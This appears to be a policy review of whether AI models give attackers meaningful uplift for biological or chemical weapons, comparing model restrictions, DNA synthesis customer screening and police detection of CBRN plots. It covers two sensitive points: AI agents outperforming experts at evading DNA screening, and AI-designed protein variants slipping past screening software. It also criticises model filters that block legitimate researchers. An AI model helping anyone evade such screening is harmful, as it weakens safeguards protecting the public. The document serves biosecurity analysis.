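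Written tests point to a much larger effect. In early 2025, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, OpenAI's o3 beat 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The fourfold gain in the trial by Scale AI, SecureBio and others also came from work at a computer. In that trial, described in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 10 people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific backgrounds did programming tasks. That gain and the laboratory's figure of 1.4 measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. But *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, also finds stronger evidence of uplift for digital work than for physical work.

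Not every written test shows a large effect. A team from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights asked 527 non-experts to write plans for attacks intended to cause at least 100 casualties. Some used an unreleased model and others only public tools. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had written them (Gupta, Mohanty et al., *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, 2026). The model's instructions sometimes matched an expert's in quality, but the team confirmed a material improvement only for radiological weapons. OpenAI's framework, for example, gives biological capability priority over radiological, so a developer's priorities may not match the areas where its model helps most.

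### Why the laboratory result may already be out of date

The obvious explanation for the gap between the written tests and the laboratory is tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people gain by doing a task and find hard to put into words. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the RAND Corporation offered a different explanation for part of the gap. They reviewed the Cambridge participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, focusing on one task that began with choosing materials, a step the participants could do entirely at a computer.

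Hong and colleagues recorded 56 of the 60 participants in the AI group as requesting the right materials for this task, but only 12 completed it. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found that many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials and then used those. They counted 27 participants who used a wrong combination and another four who used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded at the bench, 12 (41 per cent) did. The models had often given bad advice on these choices, which needed no manual skill, so hands-on work seems to have been a smaller obstacle than the original figures suggested.

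Rodriguez and colleagues present the 41 per cent as an upper figure, and it probably overstates how well the beginners would have done. The people who chose correctly may also have been more careful, and the others might have failed at the bench anyway. More importantly, Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. They expect that a new trial could find greater uplift, although better answers from a model do not necessarily produce better results in the laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also reports that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live, disease-causing virus, a harder test than answering exam questions.

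Developers have become less willing to give assurances. When Anthropic expressed doubts about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it also warned, as Zhang recounts, that ruling out its next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible" with its existing methods. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, gave Canada's House of Commons a general reason that month, saying that the available tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

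A developer may be unable to rule out that a model could help someone carry out a mass-casualty attack without having evidence that it would. The model may do too well on the easy tests for them to show that it is safe, while harder tests are too slow and expensive to run on every release. The case for restricting the model at that point is that the developer can relax an unnecessary restriction later but can't undo an epidemic the model helped cause.

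### How much laboratory skill protects

Sceptics reply that a chatbot cannot give anyone manual skill. Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, another SecureBio article from autumn 2026, argue that this objection groups together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor or weeks without one, and can learn to follow a whole procedure in weeks to months. They estimate that learning to adapt a procedure takes months to years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. In their view, the simplest route to harm needs only the basic skills.

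The Cambridge trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow human cells, which the trial's designers had expected to be much harder. But only about one participant in twenty completed the core sequence, and the organisers had supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials. Someone working in a garage would have none of these and would also have to avoid attention.

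Jia and colleagues' evidence may also count against their own argument. They note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that some 7,500 students a year enter a competition to engineer living things. If basic skill were the last obstacle, a great many people would already be past it, yet almost none of them has attacked anyone. This suggests either that rarer knowledge still holds people back, in which case a model that supplies it is dangerous, or that hardly anyone wants to attack, in which case detectives and luck deserve more of the credit for how few attacks there have been.

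### What the tests leave out about attackers

Uplift trials don't measure how many people want to kill. The illustration with 30 would-be killers depends on a guess that one person in a million wants to. If the figure is one in a billion, giving 30 million people the ability would again produce an expected 0.03 attackers. Supporters of restriction can't resolve this uncertainty by pointing to the models' abilities.

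Karnofsky replies that the tests should resemble an attack as closely as safety allows. His ideal experiment would give determined, reasonably talented people some time and money and tell them to make and release a real weapon, with only some of them getting the model's help. Since nobody could allow this, he suggests safe tasks of similar difficulty, which is roughly what the Cambridge trial used. He also proposes having people chat with a human expert instead of a model. This would test his own premise, because if a good human adviser can't coach beginners from a distance, there is less reason to fear a model that is only as good as the adviser.

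Gupta and colleagues partly modelled the attacker by giving each participant a character based on real attackers, with a life history, a path to radicalisation and a motive. This makes the plans more realistic, but a volunteer playing a fanatic lacks a fanatic's persistence and fear of arrest. The Cambridge participants were paid by the hour and could not study outside their sessions. A real attacker might work much longer, or might give up after the first month of failures, so the trials could overestimate or underestimate the risk.

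Laboratory results are also a weaker guide to actual danger than they seem. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future repeat of the Cambridge trial in which AI made beginners five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. A doubling would be serious, but the risk would rise much less than beginners' success, presumably because attackers would still need intent, materials and a means of delivery. Luca Righetti, who worked on the Cambridge trial, gives his own estimate of the risk in GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*.

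### Scientists who lose access

Restrictions mostly affect people who mean no harm. *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks* (2026), an essay on a personal blog, criticizes Anthropic's recent limits on biological work for frustrating many legitimate researchers, including hobbyists. Its example is SpliceCraft, a program for designing pieces of DNA, which can no longer use one of the most advanced models. The same knowledge serves vaccine research and weapons, so a cautious filter will stop some useful work.

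Karnofsky counts this as a cost. He thinks a restriction is justified only if it reduces expected damage by more than it costs, including the benefits it delays or prevents, and he calls that a high bar. Restrictions that help prevent epidemics can meet it even when the probabilities are low. To use invented odds again, a restriction that cut the yearly chance of a $10 trillion pandemic by 0.01 percentage points would be worth $1 billion a year. The same calculation gives little support to restricting subjects that could at worst help someone kill a few people, so developers who extend their filters to those subjects can't use the best argument for filters to justify it.

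Trusted access could spare legitimate researchers much of this burden, but it assumes that experts are less dangerous than strangers. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). Anthropic blocked the work, though no law required it to. Credential checks alone would probably not have kept these users out, and a scientist who already has laboratory skills may gain more from a model than any of the beginners in the trials.

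## The case for layers, and how customer screening works

A third group of writers favors both targeting attackers and restricting AI models. They assume that every barrier will sometimes fail, so they want barriers at each stage of a plot, especially when an attacker has to buy something.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, the work of more than 100 independent experts and 30 countries, takes this approach. According to Zhang, it sorts protective measures into four layers: changes to a model's training, controls on the released model, monitoring of how people use it, and the resilience of society. No single safeguard has proved sufficient, so people in the field compare the layers to stacked slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but the next slice will often stop a threat that gets through.

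AI developers control three of those four layers. The fourth has to cover police work, suppliers' checks and hospital preparations, so a country that gave the layers equal weight would put three-quarters of its effort into models.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, the September review, also argues that no single layer is sufficient, but it puts more weight on controls outside the model. It covers many tools that aren't chatbots, such as biological design models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences and propose new ones. These models don't represent what their users intend, so developers can't train them to refuse dangerous requests. Developers can limit who gets such a model, but many publish theirs freely. One survey cited in the review found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries and examined 57 of the most advanced. Of those the surveyors classed as potentially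 dangerous, 61.5 per cent were fully open source.

### Where a plot needs a seller

A genetic sequence on a computer must be made into physical DNA before it can infect anyone, and laboratories commonly buy their DNA from companies that make it to order. In 2006 a US government advisory board recommended concentrating on this step. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) still treats it as the main point for intercepting misuse.

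A DNA supplier is in some ways better placed than an AI developer to stop an attack. Its check works the same way whether the buyer planned the order with a closed model, an open-weight model or a textbook. The buyer also gives the supplier a name, a payment and an address, which detectives often lack.

Supporters of the layered view recommend several barriers but don't settle which one a government should pay for next. An extra layer adds little if the people who get past one barrier would also get past the others.

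### How a DNA supplier checks an order

Suppose a young company in Nairobi wants part of a toxin gene for a diagnostic test. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) compares four documents on how suppliers should handle such a request: the 2024 American framework, the British guidance, an industry protocol and an international ISO standard. The four have most steps in common, and IBBIS, a Geneva non-profit, has turned those steps into forms that any supplier can use.

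The supplier checks the order itself with software that compares the requested sequence with databases of sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Some programs rank the matches by seriousness, such as Battelle's UltraSEQ, which has five tiers. Another system, SecureDNA, can compare sequences without revealing the customer's sequence or the contents of the hazard database, which should reassure companies with trade secrets. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) told suppliers that under the 2024 American framework they could exempt a sequence that technically matched but posed no known risk.

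Suppliers also run a basic identity check on every new customer, whatever the order contains. On the IBBIS form, the customer gives a name, contact details, a shipping address and an institution. The supplier checks that these details are consistent and looks for the name on government watchlists. If the order contains no sequence of concern and the customer isn't a reseller, the supplier usually asks for nothing more, so most customers notice little.

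The Nairobi company's toxin gene would trigger a second round of checks. The supplier would confirm the buyer's identity more strictly, using a video call, a commercial identity service or a government document. It would look for signs that the buyer is a working scientist, such as publications, grants or an official permit, and ask what the DNA is for. Ideally, a biosafety officer, who is responsible for laboratory safety at the buyer's institution, would sign to confirm that the institution has approved the work. A supplier that sells through a reseller also needs to establish who checks the final user.

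Staff then have to judge the answers, which is hard. Suppliers told Carter and colleagues that customers often describe their purpose only as “research purposes”. At an IBBIS workshop, a participant with a doctorate in biomedical engineering tried to assess flagged sequences from several organisms and came away with new respect for the professionals who do this work. Honest customers can also look suspicious. Some researchers at well-established universities in sub-Saharan Africa use personal email addresses, and some highly reputable laboratories have no formal approval process. The Nairobi company might have both problems. When an unfamiliar institution has no such process, IBBIS recommends that suppliers look for at least two other signs of legitimacy, such as legal registration or evidence of biosafety training.

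If the answers don't satisfy the supplier, it can refuse the order and report it. A policy the United States adopted in November 2026 will make such reports more routine. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the screening service will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and the supplier will report any concern it can't resolve. Suppliers must also keep their records for at least eight years. These records can help staff recognise a returning customer and help investigators find out who bought what after an incident.

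Some laboratories print their own DNA on a benchtop synthesiser, so no outside company handles the order. The American policy requires these machines to block any job that a verified screening service hasn't authorised, except for limited offline use under set conditions.

### Poisons and explosives

Keller, who wanted a poison, would face an older system that relies on lists, licences and sellers' suspicion. Under Britain's Poisons Act 1972, a member of the public needs a licence to buy or hold listed poisons and explosive precursors (chemicals used to make explosives). The EU's Regulation 2019/1148 bars the general public from buying the more dangerous precursors, though member states may license some sales. It also requires sellers to report suspicious transactions within 24 hours, such as those where the customer can't explain what the product is for.

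ProtectUK's *Threat from Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear (CBRN) Terrorism* (2024), guidance from Britain's counter-terrorism police, refers businesses to established reporting procedures for controlled drugs, poisons, explosives and other hazardous substances. It also asks the public to report stockpiling.

Licensing moves the vetting of buyers from the seller to a public authority. A DNA supplier has to work out for itself whether a stranger's laboratory is real, whereas a shop selling a regulated poison mainly has to check the buyer's licence. Keller would have to bring himself to the authorities' attention before he could legally buy anything on the list, and if he tried to buy without a licence, the seller would have good reason to report him.

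The EESC (2026), an advisory committee that represents employers, unions and other groups in EU lawmaking, recommends applying this model to DNA by licensing the end users of sensitive products, much as authorities already control the ingredients of illegal drugs. Suppliers would no longer have to judge customers themselves, which they are badly placed to do. Licensing would add delay and paperwork, because a public office would have to assess every laboratory that wanted a flagged sequence.

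### Checking the users of AI models

Trusted access to an AI model works much like the second round of a DNA check. The developer filters sensitive biology or security questions for everybody by default. A researcher who needs more access proves who they are and describes the work, and the developer relaxes particular filters for that account. Zhang cites Anthropic's identity checks on Claude users as an example of access screening. Anthropic held Mythos back from the public and planned restricted access to it through a programme called Project Glasswing.

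*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* treats access control as the most important safeguard for biological models, because later safeguards depend on it. The review also recommends giving qualified people who work on defence privileged access to the strongest models, so that protective technology matures before the means of attack.

A DNA supplier's part ends at delivery, but an AI developer sees each new question a user asks and may notice when the questions stop matching the stated project. The developer can then close the account or, in a serious case, tell the police.

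But the developer's judgement is harder in other ways, because the developer has to interpret conversations, whereas a supplier can match a sequence against a list. Many AI users are also private individuals with no biosafety officer to vouch for them. The hobbyists who have complained about Anthropic's limits on biology would be among the most likely to fail a check built around universities and companies. Carter and colleagues count community laboratories among the legitimate customers for DNA, and an AI developer that wanted to be fair to amateurs would need a similar way to recognise them as legitimate users.

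### The law in late 2026

The American policy of November 5 replaced the 2024 framework. President Trump had ordered a replacement in May 2025 within 90 days, a deadline the White House missed by 15 months. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers and send every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the letters of DNA, to a screening service that has passed tests by NIST, the US standards agency. The 2024 framework had started at 200 nucleotides, with a planned reduction to 50, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. The new system relies on NIST's verification, whereas the old one relied mainly on suppliers to attest to their own compliance, according to CITI Program's guide for research institutions,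 *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. A recipient that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. These penalties are severe for a university but would not deter someone who has never applied for a grant. *A risk-based framework* cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. The policy would also not cover Keller, who is using his savings, and a supplier that serves only private customers would have no duty under it to check him.

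Scientists gave the policy a qualified welcome, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese-language report based on coverage in the journal *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the policy would make misuse harder, but found parts of its wording too loose, including the minimum length. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy covers only newly made benchtop machines. It encourages manufacturers to buy back or replace the many already in use, but does not require it.

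Bills in Congress would go further. In January, Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). It would direct the commerce secretary to make suppliers screen both orders and customers (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to merge it with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and pass the result early in the next Congress. Any bill still unfinished when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

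The EU may overtake the United States in regulating synthetic DNA. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a regulation that would require every business selling or making synthetic DNA in the EU to screen. Member states would audit the companies, and fines could reach 5 per cent of a company's annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027, though health ministers held their first debate on the proposal only in June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*.

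Britain's screening guidance, published in October 2024, is voluntary. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes it as similar to the American rules of the time, with some stricter details. Under the guidance, suppliers should verify each customer's identity on every order and ask customers to update their information every 18 months. For sequences from some regulated organisms, they should also ask for proof that the customer may legally have the sequence. Mehta and Hopkins note that Britain has no enforcement mechanism comparable to the American funding condition.

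None of the three therefore requires DNA suppliers to screen every customer, although export controls and pathogen licences catch some orders. An attacker could also order from another country. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* finds that adoption is uneven across the world, and no country has to adopt the ISO standard. China has no national screening rules, though large Chinese suppliers such as BGI have joined the industry's voluntary scheme. Mehta and Hopkins hope that trade can partly replace diplomacy. American buyers account for 30 to 40 per cent of synthetic DNA purchases, and foreign suppliers that want their business would have to comply with American rules. They think those rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of the world's orders.

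AI services have no comparable law. None of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act requires companies to check who their users are. Screening law is strictest for chemicals, which governments have worried about for decades, and partial for DNA.

### What tests of screening have found

In 2006 a buyer obtained a fragment of smallpox DNA from a supplier that had not adequately vetted the purchase. Suppliers have improved since then, but researchers keep finding gaps. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a study in which Edison and colleagues found that commercial suppliers would sell DNA that, taken together, corresponded to controlled agents. In another study, Wittmann and colleagues used AI design tools to produce variants of dangerous proteins that existing screening software did not reliably catch. They disclosed the problem responsibly, and revised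 software detected far more of the variants.

AI agents are also getting better at evading DNA screening. In ABC-Bench, a set of laboratory-related tests, every agent scored above the median human expert at this. Screening software will therefore need repeated updates. The Wittmann case is encouraging because developers could strengthen the software once they knew of the weakness, but they depend on researchers finding each weakness before an attacker does.

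Screening software also works only at companies that use it. By 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened orders, but smaller ones did so inconsistently. According to *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio hopes that by 2030 more than 80 per cent of suppliers will screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent will correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure means 90 per cent of the companies that screen, a buyer who chose a supplier at random would meet an effective check about 72 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.9). A buyer who knew which companies were lax could avoid checks much more often, so Sentinel Bio's targets include keeping attackers uncertain about which suppliers might let an order through.

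These results mostly concern the check on the order. The check on the customer is harder to test because real attackers are so rare that a supplier may never knowingly meet one. Staff see the honest customers they delayed but seldom learn whether they turned away anyone dangerous.

### Whom screening misses

Insiders already have the materials a supplier would refuse to sell them. According to the FBI, the 2001 anthrax letters were sent by Bruce Ivins, who worked with anthrax as part of his job, so checks on buyers would not have stopped him. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that insiders can also get past identity checks, authorisation and monitoring, which makes a model's own safeguards less effective against them.

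A legitimate customer may also become dangerous after passing screening, and much of what a supplier checks would stay the same. A researcher who passes in January and decides in June to kill people would still have the same employer, publications and shipping address. Britain's 18-month renewal would probably catch a change of job sooner than a change in intentions. Colleagues, biosafety officers and AI developers that monitor use have a better chance of noticing, since they see what the person does after the check.

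Buyers of ordinary materials are the largest group, and no one can usefully vet everybody who rents a van. ProtectUK includes household chemicals among the substances that can cause harm, and a shop can't ask every customer to justify buying those. DNA screening is irrelevant to most of the CBRN events that START counted, because those involved chemicals. Gronvall adds that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without having it made from scratch. She considers screening necessary but wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural epidemic.

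Customer screening works best against skilled strangers with no institution behind them. Esvelt hopes the American policy will lead suppliers to screen everyone, which would make it harder for skilled people acting alone to get dangerous DNA. Supporters of model restrictions worry most about similar people. Keller might learn a great deal of biology from a model, but he still wouldn't have an employer or a biosafety officer willing to sign his form.

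### Between the two lines of defence

Customer screening is hard to assign to either side of the argument because the supplier assesses the buyer but controls access to the product. The supplier considers the kind of evidence a detective would, such as who the buyer is, where he works and whether his explanation makes sense. Refusing the sale resembles a model's refusal because it denies him one particular thing. If the supplier also reports him, the police can deal with his intentions.

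People who want to spend first on targeting attackers can support customer screening because it singles out suspicious buyers and leaves most others alone, and people who want to restrict capabilities first can support it because it keeps dangerous materials out of reach. Karnofsky thinks tight control of manufactured DNA might stop even a well-advised attacker. If so, better screening of DNA buyers would weaken the case for restricting what models tell people about biology.

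AI companies have an interest in this conclusion. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June calling for compulsory screening of DNA orders. They may well be right, but the duty would fall on a different industry. The signatures of leading American DNA manufacturers carry more weight because they would have to do the screening. But they also have something to gain from a mandate, since careful suppliers now compete with companies that save money by skipping the checks, and Mehta and Hopkins warn that large firms can absorb the cost of new rules more easily than small ones.

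## How chemical, biological and nuclear plots have been detected and stopped

Police can learn of a plot from a supplier who reports an odd order, but in the published cases they have more often heard from an acquaintance or an informant, or found the plot by accident while investigating something else. Spending more on detectives should expose more plots if deliberate police work exposes most of them, but it may achieve less than the list of foiled plots suggests if most are found by luck.

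### What the databases show

In October 2024 Binder, who leads START's work on unconventional weapons, told a conference in Florida that START's database contained 283 CBRN attacks and 308 plots that had failed or that the plotters had abandoned. He noted that a high proportion of the plots were discovered through chance encounters with the police, and that informants, undercover agents and stings had revealed relatively few. START's summary of the talk, *UWT Program Lead Presents on Terrorist CBRN Plot Interdiction*, gives no percentages.

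Binder also thinks the data understate the role of surveillance, especially electronic surveillance by the US government. Many entries list a "probable cause search" as the way police stopped a plot, meaning they searched a home or car because they had good grounds to expect evidence of a crime. The label doesn't show where those grounds came from, and Binder suspects that many of these searches followed undisclosed surveillance tips.

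The earlier paper *CBRN Terrorism Interdictions (1990-2016) and Areas for Future Inquiry*, in the journal Perspectives on Terrorism, used START's previous database and found that successful interdictions often resulted from probable cause searches and surveillance operations, and sometimes from unknown causes. This gives deliberate police work more prominence than Binder's talk did, but the two accounts need not conflict. If an officer stops a speeding driver, sees something alarming and searches the car, a researcher could classify the case as either a chance encounter or a probable cause search.

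Informants have a much larger role in American data on terrorism generally. Dahl (2011), in *The Plots that Failed*, collected 176 plots against American targets, with any kind of weapon, that failed between 1987 and October 2010. In 15 of them the plotters tried to attack and failed, and in nine they called the attack off. For another 24, the public sources were too thin or contradictory to explain the failure. Police, intelligence services and other outsiders stopped the remaining 128, and Dahl recorded one or more factors that helped expose each of these.

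| What helped to expose the plot | Plots inside the US (89) | Plots overseas (39) |
|---|---|---|
| Informants, undercover officers or tips from the public | 66 | 14 |
| Intercepted calls, emails or internet posts | 11 | 6 |
| Chance encounter with police or other officials | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence or security operations abroad | 7 | 22 |
| Interrogation of detainees | 7 | 4 |
| Other police work, such as a robbery inquiry | 6 | 2 |
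| The plotters' own threats or announcements | 5 | 0 |

Human sources played a part in 74 per cent of the domestic plots that outsiders stopped, and chance in only 9 per cent. Often a tip from the public led to the use of an informant. In January 2006 an employee of a New Jersey electronics shop watched a tape that some customers wanted copied to DVD. It showed men chanting and firing what looked like automatic rifles. He called the police the next day. The FBI placed two informants among the men, watched them for 15 months and then arrested them for plotting to attack the Fort Dix army base.

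Dahl found that the authorities foiled most plots by obtaining precise information about particular people, usually through ordinary domestic police work. He used the figures to challenge the view, held by many officials after September 11, that the government already had the clues it needed and had failed to connect them. His finding would favour spending on investigators and on handling tips over spending on better analysis.

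But he noted that because he collected only failed plots, he could not tell whether informants had been just as common around successful ones. His data also end in 2010, before most of the online networks where extremists now meet.

### Why the American and global figures differ

Binder and Dahl differ partly because they define human sources differently. Dahl includes a shop worker's phone call, whereas Binder was talking about informants, undercover agents and stings. Dahl also counted plots involving every kind of weapon, and CBRN plots are a small and unusual part of terrorism.

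The openness of American courts probably explains more. START compiles its data entirely from public sources and doesn't interview anyone involved in the investigations. The United States accounts for 21.1 per cent of the events in its main database and 34.6 per cent of the individuals in its database of people. Binder thinks this mostly reflects the relative transparency of American courts, since many other countries restrict access to records and may never name a suspect. American trials also tend to expose informants, because prosecutors play their recordings to the jury and the defence accuses them of entrapment. If a more secretive country stopped a plot by the same means, the database might record the plot without usefully explaining how it was stopped, so the global figures are likely to undercount informants as well as surveillance.

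American plots also reached an attack or an attempt less often, in 49 of 125 events (39 per cent) compared with half of the events elsewhere. In Britain, at least 22 of 31 events stopped before an attempt. In Iraq, 42 of 52 events reached an attack or an attempt, but the country was at war for much of the period and few people could document a chemical plot that stopped earlier. Good policing and good record-keeping would both lower that share, and START's data can't separate the two effects.

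Some evidence suggests that police effort matters. The number of plots that failed or that the authorities stopped before an attack rose and fell over the years, and Binder thinks the surges match periods of stronger enforcement. One surge, from 2015 to 2020, when Islamic State was expanding its operations abroad, included 36 plots that were abandoned or stopped. But more plotting would also give the police more to find, so the match doesn't prove that extra enforcement caught a larger share.

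### How individual plots came to light

*Chemical Terrorism* (2024), a report by the US National Academies, reviewed nine domestic plots that the authorities stopped. Informants or undercover officers were involved in at least five of them. In Dallas in 1997, the FBI and local police arrested four people who planned to blow up a natural gas plant, believing this would release a large amount of toxic gas. The police knew of the plot because one member of the group was an informant. The same year, an undercover agent from the tax service infiltrated a far-right group in Oregon and identified James Bell, who had advocated attacks on tax officials and turned out to have a significant quantity of sodium cyanide.

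Jeffrey Detrixhe came to the FBI's attention in 2008 during an inquiry into a white supremacist group. He offered an informant a drum containing 62 pounds of sodium cyanide for $10,000. It isn't clear that he meant to use it himself, and he admitted having second thoughts because the buyer would probably do something bad with it. Nobody has explained publicly how he got so much cyanide, and the published account doesn't mention a seller noticing anything odd.

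In these three cases, the authorities had someone close to a violent or extremist group before they knew a chemical was involved. Supporters of actor-focused work describe it as broad because, as here, investigators don't need to predict the weapon. Having someone close to a group offers less protection against Keller, who doesn't belong to one.

Demetrius Van Crocker, a Tennessee farmhand who had once belonged to a neo-Nazi organisation, is a better comparison. The FBI's *Tip Leads to Sting, Prison for Plotter* (2006) reports that most people who knew him ignored his rants against the government. One person took his talk of blowing up a courthouse seriously and called the state police, who told the FBI. In September 2004 the FBI opened a case and sent in an undercover agent, whom Van Crocker asked for nerve agent and explosives. Agents arrested him seconds after the goods changed hands,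 according to the Memphis Flyer, a local newspaper, and by late October he faced charges. The police work took about two months, but detecting the plot depended on Van Crocker talking about it and someone reporting him.

In 2004 the FBI was investigating Myron Tereshchuk for online extortion. When agents searched his home, they found materials for hand grenades, items for making ricin (a poison from castor beans) and literature on poisons. There is no public sign that anyone had suspected him of planning a chemical attack. The National Academies cite the case as an example of discovery by luck, which they consider a problematic strategy.

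This kind of luck is more common than it sounds, because a person preparing an attack does many things that can go wrong. In December 1999, a customs officer at a port in Washington State became suspicious of Ahmed Ressam, who was crossing the border to carry out a bombing. In Manila in 1995, plotters who wanted to blow up a dozen airliners started a fire in their flat, and the authorities investigated. Others commit unrelated crimes. According to the FBI, one of three people federal agents arrested in 2003 over a chemical weapon pleaded guilty only to helping transport false identity documents.

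The longer a plot takes to prepare, the more likely an accident is to expose it. If the risk of such an accident were 5 per cent each month, it would be about 46 per cent over a year (1 − 0.95^12) and 14 per cent over three months. Anything that shortens preparation, including better technical advice, would therefore make accidental discovery less likely. Counterterrorism budgets pay for little of this protection directly, because it comes from patrols, customs posts and fire brigades. Spending on training their staff to recognise what they find might do more than spending on another specialist team.

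A few plotters reveal themselves by making threats. In 1999 James Kenneth Gluck wrote to judges in Colorado threatening biological warfare, and police who searched his Florida home found what he needed to make ricin. *Suspicious Preoperational Activities and Law Enforcement*, which examined American terrorism between 1972 and 2013, found that threats were more frequent than some other kinds of suspicious behaviour.

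Online talk has since become another source of leads. Jarrett William Smith, an American soldier, posted on social media about wanting to fight in Ukraine with a violent far-right group. The FBI has not disclosed how it learned of the posts. A confidential informant then supplied more information, and Smith gave an undercover FBI employee what he claimed were instructions for chemical weapons. The FBI arrested him in 2019, and he pleaded guilty to distributing information about explosives and weapons of mass destruction. Smith offered the kind of advice that developers train their AI models to withhold, but anyone who asked him for it would have had to reveal their interest to another person. A plotter who can ask an AI model instead avoids that risk, unless the developer is monitoring the model's use.

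Published accounts of other plots describe the poison but give little detail about how the plot was discovered. In a September 2026 review in CTC Sentinel, West Point's terrorism journal, Bergen lists a Tunisian Islamic State supporter who tried to make ricin in Cologne in 2018, and a doctor with links to the group's Afghan branch whom Indian authorities arrested in Gujarat in 2025 with material suitable for making it. Neither man used a ricin weapon. Bergen mentions them to show how little terrorists have achieved with ricin, and does not explain what led the police to either man. These cases would be among the most useful to understand because they are recent and happened outside the United States.

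### What a sting proves

Some foiled plots might never have existed without the police. Mother Jones' *The Informants* (2011) described a pattern in FBI cases in which informants reported people who had expressed sympathy for terrorists, and an undercover operative posing as a radical then approached one of them. Sometimes the operative proposed the plot and provided the explosives. After the arrest, officials announced that they had foiled another attack. If the magazine is right, the number of foiled plots depends partly on how many stings the FBI chose to run.

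Van Crocker's case only partly fits this pattern. He was talking about attacks before the FBI heard of him, and an ordinary citizen raised the alarm. But only the agent appeared able to supply what he wanted. Although Van Crocker had boasted of making a chemical weapon, the National Academies found no evidence that he had done so.

Crocker appealed, but Judge Damon Keith, writing for a federal appeals court, affirmed his conviction and sentence in *United States v. Crocker* (2008). Another appeals court upheld the conviction of Crawford, a New York Klansman who had plotted to build a radiation weapon, as Patterson Belknap's *The Klansman and His Death Ray* reports. Such rulings settle whether a defendant broke the law and had a fair trial, but not whether he could have obtained the weapon from someone else, which affects how many lives a sting saves.

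A sting is therefore much better evidence of intent than of capability. In 2004 that was a good reason to doubt that arresting a farmhand had prevented a massacre. There would be less reason for doubt if AI models gave people like him real competence, because the men caught in stings would be closer to carrying out what they say they want. In that respect the possibility of AI uplift strengthens the case for undercover work, but officers could still create plots among people who would otherwise only have talked.

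### Nuclear and radioactive material

Attempts to get nuclear material account for only 3 per cent of the events in START's database. Ackerman and Jacome (2018), in *WMD Terrorism*, explain that governments guard complete warheads closely and that producing fissile material is too complex and costly for any known terrorist group, and too easy to detect. A group is more likely to look for existing material, perhaps from a thief or an insider who wants to sell it.

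Because sellers need a buyer, police can pose as one, arrest the seller when he offers the material, and recover it. Ackerman and Jacome think that police and intelligence services around the world have become skilled at these stings. The objection to stings is weaker here, because police recover real material that nobody else can then buy. But frequent stings could still persuade some thieves that a market exists when there are few real buyers.

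Border checks are meant to catch what sting operations miss. After September 11 the United States paid for radiation detectors at foreign ports and set up similar defences at its own. American officials also examine shipping data for more than 80 per cent of the containers bound for the country by sea. According to the National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), however, customs officers typically inspect only about 3 per cent of containers on arrival, and a fraction of 1 per cent go through imaging equipment at the foreign ports where they are loaded. A 2007 law requires every container to be scanned before it leaves for the United States, but successive homeland security secretaries have waived the rule every two years.

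Radiation detectors don't reliably find concealed material, and a boarding party can't practically reach one container in a stack on a ship at sea. *Nuclear Terrorism* concludes that finding a well-hidden radioactive device in an otherwise trusted shipment would be very difficult without an intelligence tip. At a busy port, officers using detectors therefore depend on investigators to tell them which of thousands of containers to open.

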